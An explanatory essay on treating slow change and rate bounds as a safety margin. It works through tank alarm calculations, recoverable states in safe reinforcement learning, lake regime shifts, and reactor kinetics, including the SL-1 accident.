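# Inertia and limits on the rate of change as a safety margin

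## The argument from slow change and its time budget

A quantity has inertia if it changes only gradually when something pushes on it. A lake warms slowly because a large mass of water has to absorb heat. The level in a wide tank and the extent of a forest also have inertia. Engineers and ecologists rely on this slowness in a kind of safety argument, which holds that someone can stop a danger because it develops slowly.

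The argument assumes that a quantity will do irreversible harm if it goes far enough, but cannot change faster than a known rate. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation, a controller or a learning program, monitors it. The rate limit guarantees a minimum time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, so an agent that can notice and act in less than this time will act before the harm becomes permanent.

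Stated this way, the argument is hard to dispute but not yet very useful, because it contains no numbers. Adding them requires distinguishing several things that people lump together in ordinary speech.

### The terms

A *rate bound* is a stated maximum on how fast a quantity can change, together with the conditions under which the maximum holds. For example, the water level in a tank might rise by at most half a metre an hour as long as a single pump feeds the tank. A *Lipschitz bound* is more general, and limits how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. When the input is time, a Lipschitz bound is a rate bound. The input can also be position. If a seabed drops by no more than 10 cm for each metre travelled, a crew that has measured the depth at one spot can work out the maximum depth nearby.

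*Permanent damage* is harm that no later action available to the agent can undo. The *point of no return* is the last state from which some available action can still prevent such damage. It can come well before any damage is visible. For a driver heading for a cliff, it is the last spot where braking can still stop the car before the edge. The *margin* is the distance from the present state to the point of no return. The *time budget* is the shortest time in which the margin could run out under the rate bound. With a margin of 3 m and a bound of 0.5 m an hour, the time budget is six hours.

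The agent's own delays use time from that budget. *Detection delay* runs from the start of a dangerous change to the moment the agent concludes that it is happening. *Reaction time* runs from that conclusion to the moment the corrective action takes effect, including the time spent deciding what to do. *Committed change* is any further change that happens after the corrective action has begun, because the system keeps moving. *Model error* is the difference between what the agent's model predicts and what the environment does. For example, if a contractor has connected a second pump without telling anyone, the rate bound is wrong, and so is every figure an engineer has computed from it.

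### The basic condition

An agent with a gauge usually acts on an alarm level. The argument from slow change holds if the alarm lies far enough from the point of no return, which means:

> alarm distance ≥ rate bound × (sampling interval + time to confirm + reaction time) + measurement error + committed change

The sum includes the full sampling interval, the time between readings, because the quantity may cross the alarm level just after one reading and go unnoticed until the next. Confirmation takes more time because a single odd reading may come from a faulty gauge. Sampling and confirmation together make up the part of the detection delay that falls after the crossing. Delay before the crossing is not counted. Measurement error and committed change are outside the bracket because they are already distances.

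The driver's point of no return, as described above, already includes the braking distance, but the condition counts that distance separately, as committed change. In the condition, the point of no return therefore means the last state at which an action with full and immediate effect would still work, which for the driver is the cliff edge. Either definition gives the same alarm, provided each metre is counted only once.

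Refineries and chemical plants call the time budget "process safety time". EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* explains that the international standard for automatic safety systems in these plants treats it as a property of the process alone, so a quicker operator does not lengthen it. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, compute it as the hazardous value minus the alarm setting, divided by the rate of change. This is the core of the basic condition, rearranged to give a time instead of a distance.

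However, EEMUA measures the time from the failure, while the formula in Akintoye and Harrow measures it from the alarm. If the level in a tank takes four hours to rise from its usual point to the alarm, the two figures differ by four hours. An assessor who compared the operator's response with the longer figure would be counting time before the alarm sounded as time the operator had to respond.

The same calculation applies when the moving quantity is a human body. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives the rule for how far a protective sensor must stand from a dangerous machine: approach speed times the system's overall response time, plus two further allowances. The standard sets the speed at 1,600 mm a second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. A machine that takes half a second to respond therefore needs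 0.8 m for a walking person before any allowance. For robots that share a workspace with people, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* uses a longer formula that includes the person's movement, the robot's reaction, its stopping distance (committed change, in the terms used here), an allowance for reach, and the uncertainty in both positions. This is harder than the calculation for a tank because the speeds of robot and person keep changing, so the software has to recompute the distance continually.

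### A worked example

In this invented example, the level in a tank must not pass 10 m, because above that height liquid escapes into the ground and nobody can recover it. The level can rise at most 0.5 m an hour. An operator reads the gauge every 15 minutes, and the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 m. Confirming an alarm takes 15 minutes. The operator then needs 30 minutes to decide and reach the valve, which takes 6 minutes to close. Nothing flows in after the valve has closed, so committed change is zero.

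The delays total 66 minutes, or 1.1 hours, during which the level can rise by 0.55 m. Adding 0.1 m for the gauge gives an alarm distance of 0.65 m, so the alarm belongs at 9.35 m.

The worst case shows why the distance can't be smaller. Suppose the true level is just below 9.45 m and the gauge reads 0.1 m low, so it shows just under 9.35 m and no alarm sounds. At the next reading, 15 minutes later, the level has reached 9.575 m and the alarm goes off. Confirmation comes at 9.70 m. The operator starts to close the valve at 9.95 m, and the valve is shut at 10.00 m, which leaves no margin.

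Doubling one term at a time, and leaving the others alone, moves the alarm as follows.

| Term doubled | New value | Alarm distance | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.65 m | 9.35 m |
| Rate bound | 1.0 m an hour | 1.20 m | 8.80 m |
| Operator's time | 60 minutes | 0.90 m | 9.10 m |
| Sampling interval | 30 minutes | 0.775 m | 9.225 m |
| Time to confirm | 30 minutes | 0.775 m | 9.225 m |
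| Gauge error | 0.2 m | 0.75 m | 9.25 m |
| Valve closing time | 12 minutes | 0.70 m | 9.30 m |

The rate bound matters most here because it multiplies every delay. If the true maximum is 1.0 m an hour and the alarm stays at 9.35 m, the level can pass 10 m only 33 minutes after the last reading below the alarm level, three minutes into the operator's half hour. The operator's delay is the longest, though that depends on what "confirm" means. If it means waiting for the next reading, a longer sampling interval lengthens both the sampling delay and the operator's, and a 30-minute interval adds as much delay as a slow operator. The ranking also depends on these particular numbers, and a gauge error of 0.6 m would put the gauge first in the table.

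Industry has a rough substitute for this calculation. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, reports the usual rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in under half of the process safety time, and describes it as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. Applied to the whole chain of delays in the invented tank, the rule gives a budget of 2.2 hours, which requires a margin of 1.1 m plus the gauge error and puts the alarm at 8.80 m. This is the same level as the table gives for a doubled rate bound. In this tank, then, the rule protects against a rate bound that is wrong by a factor of two, and how far it can be trusted depends on the reasons for thinking that the error is no larger.

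Alarms on real tanks are set by the same arithmetic, with tighter figures. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) after the overfill and explosion at the Buncefield depot. It describes a tank whose level can rise 2.43 m an hour. The tank's owner timed emergency exercises and chose ten minutes as a cautious estimate of the time needed to stop the flow. The level can rise 0.4 m in that time, so the highest alarm is set at 20.0 m, 0.4 m below the level at which the tank overfills. A lower alarm at 19.6 m allows another ten minutes, so the upper one should seldom sound.

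Another tank in the same guidance has an automatic trip that stops the flow within two minutes, and its alarm distance is 0.08 m. The Health and Safety Executive calls this a minimum, which the owner might have to increase to allow for surges in the level and for liquid that expands after the flow has stopped. The calculation doesn't include gauge error, which would exceed 0.08 m for a gauge as coarse as the invented one.

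The condition can also fail outright. Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to part of a petrochemical plant and simulated three faults. In one, a closed refrigerant valve let the temperature at a compressor outlet rise from its normal 62 °C past an alarm at 80 °C towards a limit of 120 °C. The other two concerned pressure and liquid level in a column. In all three, the time from alarm to limit was well below the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for an operator's response. The engineers concluded that these alarms could not count as a layer of protection, even though the alarms worked and the operators were competent.

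### Inertia in the hazard and inertia in the remedy

Inertia in a hazard lowers the bound on how fast it can change, which lengthens the time budget. Remedies also have inertia, which lengthens the reaction time and uses up the budget.

Suppose the valve on the hypothetical tank has rusted open, and the only remedy is a hired pump that takes three hours to arrive and start. The liquid rises no faster than before and the gauge is just as accurate, but the delays now total four hours. The level can rise 2 m in that time, so the alarm has to drop from 9.35 m to 7.90 m. If the tank normally operates at 8.5 m, the alarm would sound constantly, so there is no workable setting.

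Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, found the same split in a model of a lake fishery. They studied regime shifts, which are large, abrupt and long-lasting changes in an ecosystem, caused either by angling, which managers can cut quickly, or by building along the shore, which they can reverse only gradually. Managers could still avert a shift caused by angling after it had begun, but they had to act substantially earlier if the cause was building. Statistical warning signs, such as growing variability, rose sharply only once the shift was under way, which was early enough to avert it by cutting angling but too late to avert it by restoring the shore. Carpenter explains in Devitt (2009), *Study: Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?*, that fish need the dead wood that falls into the lake and "it takes too long to grow the trees". The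 model covers one kind of lake, and its timings do not transfer to other systems. The need to act earlier when the remedy is slower should still apply, because it follows from the basic condition.

Organisations also have this kind of inertia. In *Climate Change 2001*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that years to decades usually pass between seeing the need to respond to a major challenge and carrying out a solution. It added that human inertia, unlike physical inertia, is not fixed, because societies can move quickly under pressure, sometimes at a high price, for instance by scrapping equipment early. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related comparison for learning programs, in which the risk of unsafe behaviour can rise when predicted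 changes exceed the program's capacity to recover.

The hazard's own inertia also has drawbacks. The IPCC defined inertia as delay, slowness or resistance in a system's response, including change that continues after its cause has gone. In the climate, the lag between emissions and their effects gives people what the IPCC called a "breathing space", but it also means that much of the change is already unavoidable when they act. In one model analysis that the IPCC cites, the Pacific would still have had 5 to 12 cm of sea-level rise during the 21st century if all greenhouse gas emissions had ended in 1995, and 14 to 32 cm if they had ended in 2020. A more recent IPCC glossary calls such unavoidable future change "climate change commitment". An assessor who lowers the rate bound because a hazard is sluggish therefore has to check whether the same sluggishness raises the committed change, and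 include both effects in the assessment.

### Questions for an assessor

Someone who meets the claim "it moves slowly, so we would notice in time" can put these questions to whoever makes it:

1. What is the last state from which an available action still prevents permanent damage?
2. How fast can the quantity move towards that state, and under what conditions does the bound hold?
3. How often does anyone measure it, how large is the error, and how long does confirmation take?
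4. How much time passes between that conclusion and an effective remedy, and how much change follows even then?
5. How wrong could the model behind these figures be?
6. When someone puts all the figures together for one real system, is any time left over?
7. If the agent has to learn the limits of its environment while acting in it, what can anyone prove about its safety in the meantime?
8. If the time budget is too short, can someone slow the change on purpose, and at what cost?

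## Finding the last moment at which action still works

Someone who waits for a slow danger to cause visible damage will usually act too late. If the hired pump is the only remedy for the overfilling tank, the operator has to order it before the level passes 8.5 m, because the level can rise another 1.5 m in the three hours before the pump starts. At 8.5 m, nothing has spilled and nothing looks wrong. An assessor who measures the margin to 10 m, where the damage happens, overstates it by 1.5 m.

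Biggs and colleagues drew the same conclusion for ecosystems. They argued that managers should not wait for evidence of harm, because by the time harm is apparent, it is often too late to avert the change. The safety margin has to end at the point of no return, which is harder to find than damage because there is no visible sign when it is crossed.

### Recoverable and irrecoverable states

The *unsafe set* is the set of states that count as harm. A state is *recoverable* if the agent has an available policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, that keeps the system out of the unsafe set forever rather than only postponing harm. A state outside the unsafe set is *irrecoverable* if the agent has no such policy. The point of no return lies on the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states.

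A toy car moving along a row of squares towards a wall is a small example. Each turn, the driver may raise the speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and the car then advances its new speed in squares. From a speed of 4, the hardest braking moves the car 3 squares, then 2, then 1, and then it stops, so it needs six free squares. With only five, the car hits the wall by the third turn whatever the driver does, although it may not hit anything in the first two turns.

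The same five squares are ample at a speed of 2. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on speed as well as distance from the wall, so its description has to include both.

### How far ahead a planner has to look

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) turns this idea into a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program also learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate actions before taking them. An engineer has to list the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones, because listing those would require knowing in advance how the environment behaves.

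Instead of relying on that list, the method assumes there is some number of steps, H\*, within which every possible sequence of actions from any irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe state. This rules out states from which failure is inevitable but can take arbitrarily long. With a perfect model, the program can then conclude that a state is recoverable if it finds any sequence of actions that avoids unsafe states for H\* steps.

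For the toy car with a top speed of 4, H\* is 3. A planner that looks only two turns ahead would accept the state with five free squares, because the car can brake for two turns without crashing. If the top speed is 10, a car that can no longer avoid a crash can brake for eight turns and hit the wall on the ninth, so the planner has to look nine turns ahead.

The slower the failure, the further ahead the planner has to look, which partly offsets the benefit of inertia. If a lake takes 40 years to deteriorate after deterioration becomes unavoidable, a manager who wants to prevent it needs a forecast that reaches at least 40 years ahead. Long forecasts are also less accurate. Thomas and colleagues point out that a learned model has to use its own predictions as inputs for the next step, so its errors compound.

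Slow failure has a further cost in their method, which discourages unsafe states with a penalty. A program that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses an amount C at every step. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step, which is slightly below 1. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can at best earn the highest reward for H\* steps and then lose C for ever after. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward for ever. Comparing the two sums shows that the program will always prefer the safe action if

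> C > (highest reward − lowest reward) / γ^H\* − highest reward

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.11 if H\* is 10 steps, 1.7 if it is 100, and 151 if it is 500. The program discounts a distant failure so heavily that only a very large penalty outweighs the rewards collected before the failure.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. Looking ten steps ahead worked slightly better than looking five. The method did about as well as rival methods or better, with a fraction of their safety violations, though it still had some. These bodies fall quickly once they lose their balance, which suits a method built on short forecasts, so the result is little evidence about hazards that take thousands of steps to unfold.

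### One lake, two last moments

The lake fishery that Biggs and colleagues modelled is a slow hazard. Their model, which according to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* came out of a series of experiments on whole lakes, contains a predatory fish and a smaller fish that it eats. The smaller fish eats plankton and the predator's young, which gives the lake two self-sustaining states. When adult predators are plentiful, they keep the smaller fish scarce, and enough of their young survive to replace them. When the smaller fish is plentiful, it eats most of the young, and the predators cannot come back.

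Anglers can push the lake from the first state to the second by removing adult predators. People who build along the shore can do the same by removing the fallen trees in the shallows where young predators hide. Managers can quickly reverse only the effect of angling.

According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), managers could prevent a permanent change by cutting the catch as late as 10 years into the shift if angling was the cause, but had to begin restoring the shore at least 45 years before the shift started if the cause was building. Measured from the start of the shift, the two deadlines are some 55 years apart, mostly because restoring the shore takes longer than cutting the catch.

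It is hard to see how statistical warning signs, such as rising variance, changing skewness and growing similarity between successive measurements, could have given 45 years' warning for the shoreline. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes an experiment in which researchers forced a shift in a real lake by adding predators. Such signs appeared there more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

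A second model, of a different kind of lake damage, separates the slowness of the lake from the slowness of the people. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, simulated a lake that changes from clear to nutrient-rich as phosphorus accumulates, using figures for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The phosphorus came either straight from an industrial pipe or from farmland, where it seeps slowly through the soil. Slow managers waited 10 years and then took 50 more to halve the inputs, while fast ones started at once and ended all inputs within two years.

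Even the slow managers prevented the shift with 30 years' notice when the phosphorus came from a pipe. When it came from farmland, even the fast managers needed at least 35 years, and the slow ones needed at least 70. The soil had stored phosphorus and kept releasing it after farmers stopped adding more, which is an example of committed change.

Having to act 70 years ahead also makes it hard to see the shift coming in time. Phosphorus returning to the water from the lake-bed sediment is what finally causes the shift. In the farmland case, this release was at a thousandth of its maximum rate 60 years before the shift. Slow managers had to begin a decade earlier, when there was even less to measure.

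### Borrowed time after a threshold

Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts*, took a more hopeful view of slow change. An ecosystem's *threshold*, or tipping point, is the level of stress above which its old state can no longer sustain itself. An ecosystem pushed past this level may take a long time to shift to its new state, and until it has, people can still bring it back by reducing the stress. Hughes and colleagues called this period borrowed time. It allows stress to overshoot the threshold temporarily without causing a permanent shift.

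This is consistent with the fishery model, where cutting the catch 10 years into the shift is an overshoot that ends well. It also shows that the threshold, which is a level of stress, differs from the point of no return, which is a state of the whole system and depends on what people can still do.

The simplest equation with a threshold of this kind shows what the length of the borrowed time depends on. Let x be the distance the lake has moved from its state at the threshold, and let m be the amount by which the stress exceeds the threshold. The lake then changes at the rate

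> dx/dt = m + x²

As long as m is positive, the rate is never zero, so the lake keeps moving towards collapse, slowly at first. Suppose managers suddenly cut the stress to an amount c below the threshold. The rate becomes x² − c. If x is still below √c, the rate is negative and the lake recovers, but if x is above √c, the lake collapses despite the cut. If x starts at 0, it reaches √c after a time of arctan(√(c/m)) / √m, which is how long managers have to make the cut.

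With invented values, c = 0.01 and time in years, the result is as follows.

| Stress above the threshold (m) | Time left for the cut |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 22 years |
| 0.01 | 7.9 years |
| 0.04 | 2.3 years |

A small overshoot leaves much more time to act than a large one. A deeper cut also leaves more time. With m at 0.01, making the cut four times as deep extends the period from 7.9 years to 11. All these figures assume an instant cut. If the stress comes down gradually, x keeps growing in the meantime, so managers have to start earlier. The delay therefore helps most when managers can reduce the stress quickly and by a large amount.

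*The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) simulated a lake that pollution from shoreline houses had already pushed past its threshold. The municipality acts when nutrients reach a chosen level, and each homeowner then decides whether to upgrade. In one set of runs that Stockholm Resilience Centre (2020) describes, the owners were only moderately willing to upgrade and nobody enforced the rule. The study concluded that people can still reverse a regime shift, but that late policies and slow compliance can greatly lengthen the restoration. Contamin and Ellison likewise found that acting sooner shortened the lake's recovery even when it was too late to prevent the shift.

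The difficulty with borrowed time, as Hughes and colleagues stressed, is that people easily miss or deny a slow shift. When a fishery declines a little each year, there is no particular day on which to raise the alarm, and those who profit from it can always ask for another season of data. Conclusive evidence may also arrive too late to act on. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* concluded that cod in the western Baltic had passed a tipping point, based on abrupt changes in the population records, altered relationships between the population and its surroundings, and signs of a new stable state. A new stable state is persuasive evidence of a shift, but by the time it has formed, much of the borrowed time has run out.

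An assessor should therefore treat the period after the threshold is crossed as a margin for error. A plan that relies on this period from the start needs good evidence that the ecosystem responds slowly and that people will recognise the overshoot and act before that period ends.

### When the boundary depends on speed

So far the threshold has stayed fixed while the stress moved towards it. In some systems the threshold also moves, and a fast increase in stress can then cause a collapse at a level the system would have survived if the stress had increased slowly. Ecologists call this a rate-induced shift.

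In *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, Chaparro-Pedraza (2021) explained how evolution can produce such shifts. In the simplest of three models, a population breeds best when an inherited trait, such as the temperature it prefers, matches its environment. Stress is how far the environment has moved from its initial state. If the trait cannot evolve, the population collapses when stress passes 1.95 on the model's scale. If the trait can evolve, natural selection gradually shifts it towards the new conditions, and the threshold rises to 2.2.

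The population survives at any speed of change if the stress stays below 1.95, and always collapses if it goes above 2.2. In between, the outcome depends on whether the trait evolves fast enough to keep up with the stress. The population adapted in time when the stress rose to 2.0 over 100 days, or 0.02 a day, but collapsed when the stress reached the same level in 50 days. More genetic variety made evolution faster and could prevent the collapse even when the stress rose rapidly.

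In the basic condition, a faster change uses up the margin sooner. Here it can also shrink the margin, which complicates the argument from slow change. A population at a stress of 1.8 is 0.4 from the upper threshold if the change is slow enough for evolution to keep pace, but the usable distance may be as little as 0.15 if it is not. Doubling the speed can therefore cut the time available to much less than half.

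The effect isn't always permanent. In a variant of the model where adaptation reduces survival less, the population collapsed after a fast rise to some of these levels but recovered while the stress stayed high. Chaparro-Pedraza warned against relying on this, because the equations let a population of almost zero keep evolving, which an extinct one cannot do. A real recovery would therefore need immigrants already suited to the new conditions.

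The other two models, of a predator and its prey and of a shallow lake, behaved similarly, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the details of one species. The evidence is still theoretical. Chaparro-Pedraza noted that nobody had documented a rate-induced shift in a natural ecosystem, partly because records of past collapses seldom include changes in the organisms' traits. An assessor has reason to check for the effect wherever safety depends on something adapting, but cannot yet say how common it is.

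### Placing the boundary when its position is uncertain

In practice, the assessor must estimate the threshold from a few models that give different results, and the remedies may be slower than promised.

One response is to treat a state as recoverable only if it is recoverable under every model consistent with the evidence. Suppose the managers of Contamin and Ellison's lake are slow to act and do not know whether the phosphorus comes from a pipe or from farmland. The last moment to act is 30 years before the shift if the source is a pipe and 70 years before if it is farmland. If they planned for the average of 50 years, they would act 20 years too late for farmland. They therefore have to plan for 70, which is 40 years earlier than necessary if the source is a pipe. Identifying the source could save them decades of needless restrictions.

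Thomas and colleagues used the same principle in their proof. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, and they call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true one. The program scores each action by the worst state in the set, assuming that it will respond as well as possible from there. If some action still scores at least as well as receiving the lowest reward forever, the highest-scoring action is safe. In situations unlike those the program has seen, the set is so wide that often no action passes this test. The worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration, so in their experiments they averaged over several models instead, which the proof does not cover.

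Where chance plays a large part, there may be no state from which recovery is certain, so the assessor has to choose an acceptable risk. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues suggest calling a state irrecoverable at level p if even the best policy leaves a probability of at least p that the system will reach an unsafe state. Lowering p moves the boundary further from the danger. Contamin and Ellison estimated such probabilities by repeating each simulation 200 times with random variation in weather and inputs. They concluded that even rapid and intensive management needed at least 20 years' warning to reduce the probability of a shift to below 5%.

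For a rate-induced shift, the threshold without adaptation, which is 1.95 in Chaparro-Pedraza's first model, is the cautious choice only if adaptation would raise it. Chaparro-Pedraza expects that the threshold could fall if an opposing species evolves, for example if algae become better at competing with the lake's plants. The assessor therefore needs to know which species are adapting before deciding which threshold is cautious.

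The assessor must still decide how to weigh acting too late against acting too early. In scoring their warning signs, Contamin and Ellison counted a late warning as five times as bad as a premature one. Under that rule, a boundary that gives late warnings in 10% of cases and premature ones in 20% scores 70, while a more distant boundary with 2% late and 45% premature scores 55, which is better. They described the factor of five as arbitrary. It is probably too low for irreversible harm, and a higher factor would push the boundary further out. At some point the boundary reaches the system's normal operating conditions, as happened with the tank and its hired pump, and the assessor then has to find a faster remedy or narrow the uncertainty.

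## Establishing how fast the quantity can change

The maximum rate of 0.5 m an hour used for the invented tank was an assumption. An engineer could get such a figure from physics, the limits of the equipment or past records. These sources can give very different answers for the same tank.

### Grounds for a rate bound

The firmest bounds come from conservation laws, under which a stored quantity of energy or matter can change only as fast as something flows in or out. Full sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts to each square metre of ground, and it takes about 4.2 million joules to warm a cubic metre of water by 1 °C. Even 24 hours of full sunshine would therefore warm a well-mixed lake 10 m deep by at most about 2 °C, and calculating this limit requires no records of past temperatures. If only the top metre absorbs the heat, as happens when warm water floats on cold, that metre can warm ten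 times as fast. In an electricity grid, the energy stored in heavy rotating machines similarly limits how fast the frequency can change after a power station fails.

An engineered limit also requires an assumption about equipment. The level in the tank rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the surface area. If the surface is 200 m² and the pump can deliver 100 m³ an hour, the level rises by at most 0.5 m an hour. This holds only while that pump is the sole source. A cautious engineer would allow for someone fitting a stronger pump by using the supply pipe's maximum flow, say 240 m³ an hour, which gives 1.2 m an hour. The pipe is a more dependable limit than the pump because replacing it takes more work, which other people are likely to notice. A limit imposed by rule, such as an order to run the pump at half power, is easier to break than either.

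Finally, suppose the operator has ten years of records in which the level never rose by more than 0.35 m an hour. The alarm levels below use the delays and gauge error from the original example.

| Ground for the bound | Largest rate | Alarm level | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the pipe | 1.2 m an hour | 8.58 m | Another way in for the liquid |
| Capacity of the pump | 0.5 m an hour | 9.35 m | A stronger or second pump |
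| Largest rate on record | 0.35 m an hour | 9.515 m | Running the existing pump at full power |

The record is the weakest basis for estimating how fast the quantity can change, because the quantity can change faster than the record shows even if nothing breaks and no one changes the equipment. If the operator relies on the record and the pump one day runs at full power, the level can rise 16 cm above the limit.

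More data helps less than one might expect. If the process does not change, so that the fastest rise is equally likely to come in any year, there is an even chance that the next ten years will contain a faster rise than the last ten. The same holds for the next 50 years compared with the last 50. The records also do not show how much faster that rise could be. If the process does change, these odds no longer apply. Lipschitz bounds estimated from a sample of measurements have the same weakness.

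Records can disprove a bound more easily than they can support it. A single observed rise of 0.6 m an hour would disprove the bound of 0.5 m an hour, but the true maximum could still be 1.2 m an hour even if ten years of records showed no such rise.

### Constant, accelerating and proportional change

So far the bound has been a constant, so doubling the margin doubles the time budget.

Some systems, like the toy car in the previous section, limit only how fast the rate itself can change. Suppose the tank has an inlet valve that opens slowly, so that the rate of rise can increase by at most 0.5 m an hour every hour. If v is the present rate, a the largest acceleration and t the time, the level rises by at most

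> v × t + ½ × a × t²

Starting from rest, the level can cover a margin of 3 m in 3.5 hours. If it is already rising at 0.5 m an hour, it needs only 2.6 hours. A larger margin helps less than it does under a constant bound on the rate, because the level moves faster as it accelerates. With the margin doubled to 6 m, a level starting from rest would take 4.9 hours instead of 3.5.

Populations, infections and chain reactions grow in proportion to what is already there. The natural bound for them is a shortest doubling time, and the time budget is

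> time left = doubling time × log₂(limit / present level)

Suppose the algae in a lake can double at most once every five days, and the fish die if the algae reach a certain density. At one eighth of that density, three doublings remain, which take at least 15 days. At half the density, one doubling remains, which could take only five days. A manager who judges safety by the distance to the limit will find it hard to accept that the lake could be 15 days from the limit when most of the margin still seems to be left.

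The formula also gives the alarm level. If the managers need 12 days to notice, confirm and act, the algae can grow by a factor of 2^(12/5), or 5.3, so the alarm must be set no higher than 19% of the limit. If the true doubling time is four days rather than five, the factor is 8 and the alarm has to drop to 12.5%. Tougher fish would not help much, because doubling the density they can survive gives the managers only one more doubling time.

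A proportional bound isn't useful for a quantity that starts at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. A passing boat can still bring algae into a lake that has none, so the assessor needs a separate bound on arrivals.

Reactor operators routinely describe power growth in multiples, using the "startup rate". *Reactor Kinetics Summary*, a page from a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook, defines this rate as the number of factors of ten by which power changes in one minute.

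### A bound that holds only inside a regime

A reactor is also the clearest example of a rate limit that depends on a regime, meaning a range of conditions in which one mechanism determines how fast the quantity can change.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reactor is "critical" and its power is steady. At k = 1.001 each generation is 0.1% larger than the last. If a generation lasts l seconds, the power grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a time

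> T = l / (k − 1)

Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they emerge the moment a nucleus splits, and a prompt generation lasts about 0.0001 s. At k = 1.001, T would then be 0.1 s, according to teaching slides from BRIN, Indonesia's research agency. BYU's *Lecture 19 notes* state that the power would grow by a factor of about 22,000 in one second, which they call far too rapid to control.

Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. Training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, explains that about 0.7% of them come from the radioactive decay of fission products, with half-lives of between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds. Course notes on nuceng.ca (2004) put their average delay at 12.5 s. The average length of a generation is then

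> 0.993 × 0.0001 s + 0.007 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.09 s

With delayed neutrons included, the mean time between neutron generations is close to 0.1 s, about a thousand times the figure for prompt neutrons alone. Almost all of that time comes from the delayed neutrons, which make up seven in every thousand. At a multiplication factor of k = 1.001, they lengthen the reactor period T, the time in which power grows by a factor of e, from 0.1 s to roughly 100 s. BYU gives a period of 83 s, at which power rises by only 1.2% in the first second.

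However, this protection holds only while k is below about 1.007. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 0.993 × 1.001, or 0.994, per generation. They would die out without the delayed neutrons, so the chain reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appear. Above that limit, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth by themselves, and the reactor is "prompt critical". According to another set of notes on nuceng.ca (2004), the prompt population then "takes over" and the power rises as though the delayed neutrons did not exist.

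The change is gradual, as DOE's *Stable Period Equation* (1993) points out: prompt criticality is a convenient marker between two time scales, and nothing abrupt happens to the neutrons there. A standard simplification that gives all delayed neutrons the same average delay shows how T shrinks on the way:

> k − 1 ≈ l / T + β / (1 + λT)

Here β is the delayed fraction, 0.007, and λ is 0.08 per second, the inverse of the average delay.

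| k | Time for power to grow e-fold |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 75 s |
| 1.003 | 17 s |
| 1.005 | 5 s |
| 1.006 | 2.2 s |
| 1.007 | 0.4 s |
| 1.008 | 0.1 s |
| 1.010 | 0.03 s |

Promising the operators 100 seconds anywhere below prompt criticality would overstate their time by a factor of more than 40 at k = 1.006. When a bound holds only inside a regime, the system therefore needs a margin from the edge of that regime as well as from the damage.

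The accident at SL-1, a small reactor at a test station in Idaho, shows how short the distance a control rod travels between critical and prompt critical can be. On 3 January 1961, after the reactor had been shut down for 11 days, a surge of power killed the three operators on duty. Investigators found the central control rod jammed 20 inches (51 cm) out from its fully inserted position. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) estimated that the reactor would have become critical with the rod at 16.7 inches and prompt critical at 17.6 inches, a difference of 0.9 inches (2.3 cm). The report concluded that somebody had pulled the rod out by hand while reassembling its drive, although it acknowledged that there was no positive proof.

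Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* reports that investigators built a mock-up and had men of different strengths lift the rod. General Electric found that lifting the rod from its critical position to 20 inches took about 50 milliseconds at maximum effort and 75 milliseconds in a casual pull. Among steady pulls, one lasting 125 milliseconds fitted the evidence best. In that pull, the rod would have moved at about 0.7 m a second and crossed from critical to prompt critical in about 34 milliseconds. That speed is less than half the walking speed used for placing protective sensors.

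At 20 inches, k was about 2.4% above 1, with delayed neutrons accounting for 0.7 percentage points and prompt neutrons for the other 1.7. With a prompt generation time of 0.000061 s, the formula for T gives 3.6 milliseconds, and General Electric settled on about 4 after allowing for effects such as the expansion of the fuel. The power peaked at some 19 billion watts. If it started from 400 watts, as in the investigators' simulations, it doubled about 25 times, which takes some 70 milliseconds at that pace, too little time for whoever held the rod to respond. At k = 1.001 and an e-folding time of 100 seconds, the same growth would take half an hour.

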